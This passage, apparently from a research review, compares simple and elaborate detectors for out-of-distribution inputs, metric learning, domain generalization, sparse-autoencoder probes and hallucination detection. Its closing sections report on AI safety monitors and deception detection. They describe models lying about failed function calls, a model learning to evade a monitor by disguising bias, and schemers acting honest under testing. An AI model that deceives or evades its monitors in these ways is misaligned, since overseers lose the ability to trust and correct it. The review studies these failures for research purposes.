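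*From Misclassifications to Outliers* proposes keeping MSP and an OOD score separate and accepting an answer only if each score exceeds its own threshold. With Mahalanobis distance as the OOD score on the ImageNet transformer, AURC fell from 98 to 77 on far-OOD images, but only from 241 to 226 on near-OOD images.

Those figures are optimistic because they use the best pair of thresholds for the test data at every step, so adding a second score can never make the result worse. A stricter experiment chose the thresholds on CIFAR images and then used handwritten digits as the unfamiliar test images. It measured F1, which is high when most accepted answers are right and the system accepts most of the familiar images that it labels correctly. F1 was 24.4% with MSP alone and 26.0% with MSP and ReAct together. Thresholds chosen on the test data gave 27.2% and 31.9%, so about two-thirds of the apparent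 gain from adding ReAct disappeared in the stricter experiment.

### Whether a classifier can recognise foreign inputs

Jaeger and colleagues object to the tests that OOD researchers use, while Yucen Lily Li and colleagues object to the detectors themselves, including MSP, in their 2025 paper *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. A classifier learns only what it needs to tell its own classes apart. If it separates cats from dogs by features that an aeroplane shares with one of them, it may confidently label the aeroplane as a cat or a dog, and nothing in its training discourages this.

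On this view, detectors measure something easier instead of determining where an image came from. Scores based on logits measure uncertainty about the label, and scores based on features measure distance from the training images. Both kinds of score often correlate with how unfamiliar an image is, but neither measures that directly.

Li and colleagues support the argument about features with two kinds of experiment. In the first, they trained a small network to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The network's features for dogs and cats overlapped almost completely, and Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 53.7%, close to chance.

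For ImageNet, Li and colleagues estimated how much information the features contain by training an "oracle", a linear classifier, on examples of both the familiar and the unfamiliar features. Even the oracle could not fully separate the two groups on difficult collections. They call the remaining error irreducible, but it is only a limit on linear separation, and a more flexible oracle might do better. However, the oracle was trained on examples of the unfamiliar images it had to detect, which a real detector is not.

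The second experiment shows that a detector can also fail to use helpful information in the features. Li and colleagues reduced the features to the few directions that best separated a particular unfamiliar collection from ImageNet. This raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than ten points on average. But the best directions for ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on textures and nature photographs, so a designer can't know which directions to keep without examples of the unfamiliar images.

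### Uncertain about the label or about the source

Ambiguous images of familiar classes are one source of error for MSP. Many ImageNet photographs contain objects from several classes, and Li and colleagues found that classifiers' predictions for these photographs were much less confident. Scores based on logits separated them from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 60%.

This result counts against MSP as a detector of out-of-distribution images. It matters much less for failure detection, where it is reasonable to send an ambiguous photograph to a person. At least for in-distribution images, MSP measures something close to what Jaeger and colleagues want to measure.

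Confident labels on unfamiliar images are more serious for both purposes because they are always wrong. Every logit score that Li and colleagues tested performed close to chance on pictures of striped textures. Across 14 ImageNet networks, these scores accepted on average more than 60% of unfamiliar images at the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar ones.

Li and colleagues found even higher rates with text. They used a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A detector using its logit scores accepted more than 95% of the examples from SNLI and more than 92% from QNLI, both foreign datasets. SNLI poses the same task with the same three labels, so the model may have been confident there because it was right, which makes the first figure weaker evidence.

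### Why the usual remedies fall short

Li and colleagues examine several remedies and argue that none changes the underlying question. Adding MSP to Mahalanobis distance helped some networks on textures but gave no clear advantage on nature photographs or ImageNet-OOD. The combination also can't separate images that have the same features.

Training with outliers helped only with images similar to those outliers. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of a third class, "anything else". The network assigned bottles and cans to the third class, but not hamsters and mice, which resemble porcupines more than they resemble cups. On CIFAR-10, Outlier Exposure improved the detection of most new classes but lowered accuracy on familiar objects in changed conditions by more than 10%.

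Other researchers estimate the uncertainty about a model's parameters, for example by comparing several trained networks. This uncertainty shrinks as the training set grows, because more data narrows the range of plausible parameters. It would vanish if the model were trained on unlimited photographs of dogs, cars and trucks, even though cats would still be unfamiliar. In a small experiment with three classes, Li and colleagues found that detection worsened as they added training data.

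Error falls slowly as models get larger. With the largest version of DINOv2 that Li and colleagues tested, even the oracle still had more than 5% error on ImageNet-OOD, and the best practical detector did worse.

Li and colleagues use a one-dimensional example to show that even a perfect model of how probable each input is among familiar data may not be the best detector of unfamiliar inputs. In their example, familiar inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0, and unfamiliar inputs follow an identical curve centred on 2. Under a perfect model of the familiar data, −2 and 2 are equally improbable, although 2 is far more likely to be unfamiliar. Ranking inputs by this model gives an AUROC of 85.5%. Treating larger numbers as less familiar gives 92.1%, the best possible result, but requires knowing which side the unfamiliar inputs will come from.

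The same thing happened with ImageNet features. As Li and colleagues made a statistical model fit the familiar features less well, it got steadily better at detecting unfamiliar images.

### How far the objection reaches

Balachandran (2026) responds to this critique in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, arguing that faulty benchmarks cause some failures that look fundamental. In a test on scanned documents, a detector had an AUROC of 32.6% on memos, which the benchmark counted as unfamiliar. But the network had trained on memos, and the detector's examples of familiar data included them. After Balachandran removed the memos and retrained the network, AUROC rose to 91.1%.

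This kind of error can't explain the results on ImageNet-OOD, whose designers removed the familiar classes by hand. Balachandran's corrected experiments also support part of the critique. Across 19 clean tests, a linear classifier that had seen the unfamiliar examples separated them with an AUROC of 87% to 100%, while detectors without such examples did worse. The information needed to separate the examples was present, but these detectors could not isolate the relevant part.

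The objection shows that these detectors must make some errors, but they can still be useful. MSP's AUROC of 79.8% on ImageNet-OOD is far above chance, and Li and colleagues themselves describe simple scores such as MSP as highly competitive. A score that doesn't directly measure whether an image is unfamiliar can still help detect unfamiliar images, as long as they tend to confuse the classifier. Nobody can guarantee that this will hold for images that haven't been collected.

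Li and colleagues recommend first deciding whether a system should flag a changed input or handle it correctly. For noisy photographs or X-rays from another hospital, they think a model that still gives the right answer is often better than one that raises an alarm. When the goal is detection, they recommend pretraining on many classes. They also call for methods that estimate the probability that an input comes from a different distribution, but do not propose one.

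## Whether other detection research shows the same pattern

Newer image detectors often lost much of their lead over MSP when researchers changed the test images, the tuning, the network or the metric. If this history is a guide to other methods, comparing them again in other fields should also shrink their published gains, for similar reasons. Two large comparisons of this kind appeared in 2020, and more recent ones cover language models.

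### Metric learning

Metric learning trains a network to turn images into lists of numbers, called embeddings, so that similar images end up close together. An image search engine can then return the pictures closest to a query. One of the oldest training methods, contrastive loss, dates from 2006. For two images of the same class at distance $d_p$ and two images of different classes at distance $d_n$, the loss is

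$$L = [d_p - m_{\text{pos}}]_+ + [m_{\text{neg}} - d_n]_+$$

where $[\cdot]_+$ replaces negative values with zero. If the limits $m_{\text{pos}}$ and $m_{\text{neg}}$ are 0 and 1, two dog photographs at a distance of 0.3 add 0.3 to the loss, and a dog and a cat at a distance of 0.6 add 0.4.

Many later papers reported more than twice the accuracy of contrastive loss. Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020), in *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, tested 13 losses on the same pretrained network. They tuned each loss with 50 rounds of automated search, using only the training classes, and then trained the network ten times with that loss's best settings. The table shows how often a test image's nearest neighbour belonged to the same class.

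| Loss | Year | Birds | Cars | Products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (pretrained network) | | 51.1% | 46.9% | 50.7% |
| Contrastive | 2006 | 68.1% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Triplet | 2006 | 64.2% | 79.1% | 72.7% |
| CosFace | 2018 | 67.3% | 85.5% | 75.8% |
| ArcFace | 2019 | 67.5% | 85.4% | 76.2% |
| FastAP | 2019 | 63.2% | 78.5% | 72.6% |

Contrastive loss did best on birds, but the best newer losses beat it by 3.7 points on cars and 3.1 on products. These leads are well outside the confidence intervals, so there had been some progress, but nothing close to a doubling.

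The causes overlap heavily with those found for image detectors. One was that papers compared methods on different underlying networks. A widely cited 2017 paper used a ResNet-50 for its own method and compared it with rivals on the older GoogleNet. Even before any metric learning, a pretrained ResNet-50 finds the right neighbour for 48.7% of the bird images, compared with 41.1% for GoogleNet. Another cause was that most papers had no validation set and chose their settings by accuracy on the test classes.

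The baseline was also badly implemented. Musgrave and colleagues trace some of the low figures for contrastive loss to a 2016 paper that used only a tiny fraction of the available pairs. Later papers copied these figures instead of rerunning the method, much as papers on open-set recognition had copied a result for MSP from an undertrained network. Some measures were misleading too. An untrained network scored 81 out of 100 for normalised mutual information on the product images because this measure favours datasets with many classes.

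Later researchers have accepted the result, but only some have adopted the protocol. *Do Different Deep Metric Learning Losses Lead to Similar Learned Features?* (2022) reuses the trained networks and repeats the conclusion that most losses perform alike under equal conditions. A textbook, *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), presents the case as an example of how wrong evaluation harms a field. *Realigned Softmax Warping for Deep Metric Learning* (2024) reruns several competing methods with the same 50 rounds of tuning and ten training runs, but leaves a full comparison of recent losses to others.

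*VOLTA* is only weak evidence of the same pattern, although its title refers to the "surprising ineffectiveness" of extra losses. In its experiments on CIFAR-10, removing any one of four extra losses made no measurable difference, but it used only three training runs per version, too few to rule out small effects. The paper also describes the full model inconsistently, in one place with the four losses and in another without them, so some of the experiments may have removed a loss that was already absent. Its comparison with other methods is no more reliable, because VOLTA used features from a network pretrained on ImageNet, while the other methods trained a small network from scratch.

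### Domain generalization

In domain generalization, a network trains on several kinds of image, such as photographs, paintings and cartoons, and must then label a kind it has never encountered, such as sketches. This is not detection research, because the network has to label the unfamiliar images correctly rather than flag them. But here too there is a simple baseline to compare with the specialised methods, which is to pool all the training images and train in the ordinary way.

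Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020, *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*) compared ordinary training with eight specialised methods on seven datasets. They tried 20 random combinations of settings for each method and test domain, and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total. They chose the settings in three ways: by accuracy on held-out images from the training domains, on a left-out training domain, or on the test domain itself. The table gives average accuracy on the unfamiliar domains.

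| Method | Chosen on training domains | Chosen on a left-out domain | Chosen on the test domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 67.0% | 63.8% | 68.9% |
| CORAL | 67.2% | 63.9% | 69.1% |
| MMD | 66.8% | 64.7% | 69.4% |
| IRM | 66.0% | 62.9% | 69.2% |

CORAL and MMD train the network to produce similar features in every domain. IRM trains it to produce features on which the same final layer works best in every domain. No method beat ordinary training by as much as one point on average, regardless of how the settings were chosen.

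IRM's results show how much tuning can matter. One dataset contains coloured digits, and the relation between colour and label changes from one domain to another. With settings chosen on the training domains, IRM scored 51.8% on these digits and ordinary training scored 52.0%. When the settings were chosen on the test domain instead, the scores were 70.2% and 58.5%. IRM's entire lead in the last column comes from this dataset. On the other six, it averages almost two points less than ordinary training.

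Ordinary training also beat the best published result on all four datasets where Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared the two, for example by 85.7% to 84.5% on a set of photographs, art, cartoons and sketches. This is weaker evidence, because they used a ResNet-50 and most earlier work on that dataset used the smaller ResNet-18. They acknowledge that the specialised methods might also improve with the same network and training. They recommend that anyone who proposes a method also explain how to choose its settings.

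Since then, researchers have examined the test data. Large networks such as CLIP train on so many web images that few styles are new to them. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) found that one web-scale training set still contained many drawings and other renditions after its designers had corrected for overlap with the test sets. In several test sets, at least 5% of the images came from the wrong domain. The paper concludes that earlier scores are very probably inflated. However, *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* (2024) reports that combining several trained networks is effective.

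### Probes built on sparse autoencoders

A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property of a text from a language model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes as it reads. Safety researchers have used probes to catch models trained to misbehave when they encounter a trigger. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that rewrites the activations as a much longer list of features, most of which are zero for any given text. Many features respond to a concept people can name, such as mentions of living rooms, so a probe that uses them might need less data or work better when the data changes.

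Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this idea on 113 yes-or-no tasks, mainly with the language model Gemma-2-9B. The baselines were five ordinary kinds of probe, including logistic regression on the raw activations. For each task, the researchers used validation data to pick the best probe, first from the ordinary probes alone and then from a set that also included sparse autoencoder (SAE) probes, and compared the two picks on the test data. This avoids the bias of naming the best detector after the test results are known.

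With plenty of training data, an SAE probe scored best in validation on 14 of the 113 tasks, but adding SAE probes to the options slightly lowered the average AUROC. They didn't improve results on average when data was scarce or one answer was much rarer than the other, and they did worse than logistic regression when some training labels were wrong. They also generalised worse on most of the eight tasks with covariate shift. One SAE feature detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 99% in English, but only 64% after translation into French.

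An earlier study had found a slight advantage for SAE probes. Kantamneni and colleagues suggest two reasons for the difference. The earlier study used a single dataset, and its baseline was weak. Its SAE probes drew on every token (a word or piece of a word) in the text by taking each feature's highest value, and the baseline did the same with the raw activations, where this works poorly. A stronger baseline learns which tokens matter:

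$$\text{score} = \sum_t a_t \,(x_t \cdot v), \qquad a_t = \frac{e^{x_t \cdot q}}{\sum_s e^{x_s \cdot q}}$$

where $x_t$ is the activation at token $t$, the learned list $q$ sets the weight of each token, and the learned list $v$ detects the property.

When SAE probes and ordinary probes both used only the last token, SAE probes outperformed ordinary ones on 2.2% of tasks. This rose to 19.6% when only the SAE probes could use every token, and fell to 8.7% when the ordinary probes were given the stronger method described above. The SAE probes' apparent advantage came mainly from less effort spent on the baseline, as with contrastive loss, and testing on one dataset may have added to it.

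SAEs did perform better in some cases. In a dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or not, a vote among three language models disagreed with 25% of the labels. On those sentences, a probe with a single SAE feature was considerably more accurate than logistic regression. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) found that classifiers built on SAE features handled unfamiliar images better than classifiers built on the original features, except with a ResNet.

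### Hallucination detectors

A language model hallucinates when it gives a fluent but false answer. Researchers test hallucination detectors on questions with known answers. To judge whether the model's answers are right, many use ROUGE-L, which measures how many words an answer shares, in the same order, with a reference answer. They commonly count an answer as a hallucination if its score is below 0.3.

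Suppose the reference answer is "Paris" and the model answers "The capital of France is the city of Paris". Only one of the nine words matches, which gives a score of 0.2, so the rule counts a correct answer as a hallucination. A detector that flags long answers would then be scored as correct for flagging this one.

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) retested six detectors on answers from two small open models, Llama and Mistral. It graded the answers with another language model, GPT-4o mini, instead of by word overlap (ROUGE-L). On 200 answers that three people also checked, GPT-4o mini's grades agreed with the human ones much better than ROUGE-L did. The table gives AUROC for questions that people typed into Google.

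| Detector | Mistral, ROUGE-L | Mistral, judge | Llama, ROUGE-L | Llama, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 85.2% | 58.4% | 70.9% | 70.0% |
| Semantic entropy | 83.6% | 72.9% | 77.8% | 74.2% |
| EigenScore | 87.3% | 66.9% | 81.6% | 68.6% |
| eRank | 92.5% | 67.8% | 82.5% | 63.2% |

Perplexity is high when the model assigns low probabilities to its own words. Semantic entropy measures how much the meanings of several sampled answers differ. EigenScore and eRank use the model's internal features.

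Correcting the mismatch between aim and metric changed which detector came first, as well as the scores. eRank came first on both models under ROUGE-L, and semantic entropy did under the judge. The correction didn't favour perplexity, the simplest detector in the table, which lost the most on Mistral. But *The Illusion of Progress* also reports that answer length could match or beat elaborate detectors such as semantic entropy, and few researchers had included it as a baseline.

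### Unfamiliar text and safety monitors

No single method has been best in tests on unfamiliar text either. *NLP-ADBench* compares 19 methods on eight text datasets. Sixteen of them apply general-purpose anomaly detectors to embeddings from a language model, and these consistently did better than specialised methods that learn from the text directly. The underlying model seems to matter more here than a specialised design. *Text-ADBench* (2025) adds that a method's past results predict its performance on a new dataset well, which would make choosing a detector easier than the lack of a single best method suggests.

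In *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation*, Abbas, Azmat and colleagues (2025) use a language model to write artificial outliers for training. They report beating their baselines by a wide margin across nine pairs of familiar and unfamiliar datasets, in some cases with no false positives. As with Outlier Exposure, the method needs to be tested on inputs unlike its training outliers.

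*At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) computes a score from SAE features that detected unfamiliar text better than entropy and at least as well as Mahalanobis distance. In one test, however, the unfamiliar texts were ordinary texts with a one-letter typo in 80% of the words. People can still read such texts, so it is debatable whether a detector should flag them, just as it is with blurred photographs.

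The closest link to AI safety is MOOD, a benchmark that Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) present in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*. They trained guard models, which classify conversations as safe or unsafe, on data that left out seven kinds of misbehaviour. These included flattery that reinforces false beliefs, scheming, and lying about a failed function call (a request to an outside program). They then added detectors that flag conversations unlike the training data.

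The guard models alone caught 39% of the failures on average. Adding two simple scores, perplexity and Mahalanobis distance, raised this to 45%, a larger gain than using a guard model 20 times the size. So old and simple detectors helped, although the combination still missed more than half of the failures.

The main measure in MOOD does not penalize such detectors for flagging harmless but unusual conversations, because it sets the false-alarm rate on safe conversations that resemble the training data. In one example, function calls always succeed in the training data. When one fails and the assistant claims that it succeeded, the detector flags the conversation because of the error message. It would presumably also flag the conversation if the assistant reported the error honestly. Feng and colleagues measure these false alarms separately, using 500 safe conversations translated into Swahili,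 and suggest adding harmless anomalies to the training data so that they are no longer unfamiliar.

Results can also depend on the language model, so testing a detector on only one can be misleading. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) tests detectors on models trained to behave differently in certain contexts. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, a version of Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 90.8% with a model from Mistral and 53.6%, close to chance, with one from Meta.

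### Detecting deception

Kantamneni and colleagues conclude that researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside networks, should put as much effort into baselines as into new methods. They base this on their own experiments, not on the history of MSP. Applying lessons from that history to deception detectors is an inference, and it faces obstacles that image research did not have.

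An image classifier has a fixed list of classes, and a person can usually check a label by looking at the picture, so researchers could clean the ImageNet-OOD test set by hand. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that nobody has a comparable set of reliable examples for strategic deception, in which a system tries to create a false belief to achieve something. They consider this lack of examples the main bottleneck in research on detecting strategic deception.

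The label is difficult to assign because it depends on what the model believes and intends. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice misleads her, but probably as a trained reflex, without aiming to change what she believes. A model told to play a dishonest character may only be following instructions. A prompt can also change what a model treats as true, in which case an apparent lie may be sincere.

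Smith and colleagues suggest checking such cases by varying the situation and seeing whether the behaviour changes as it would if the model were following a plan. Each example therefore needs its own investigation, whereas an image can be checked at a glance. Smith and colleagues think labels based on the model's written reasoning are sound for current models but may not remain so. Models trained to deceive raise the same questions about belief and intention. Role-play mislabelled as deception could reverse the ranking of two detectors, as familiar objects among image outliers can, but it would be much harder to find.

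Unlike a test photograph, a model may also adapt to its detector. Smith and colleagues describe a model trained to summarise loan applications. Its training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the other applicants more critically without mentioning their nationality. MSP also failed badly under this kind of pressure, when Hein and colleagues searched for noise images that a classifier would label with high confidence.

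Simple baselines could also lose their advantage if models adapt to avoid detection. Many safety researchers argue that a capable schemer would behave just like an honest model during tests, so only a method that examines its internal workings could tell them apart. If they are right, a simple detector based on behaviour could match an elaborate one on every example available today and still miss capable schemers, which matter most. The elaborate detector might miss them too, and testing either one would require confirmed examples of strategic deception.
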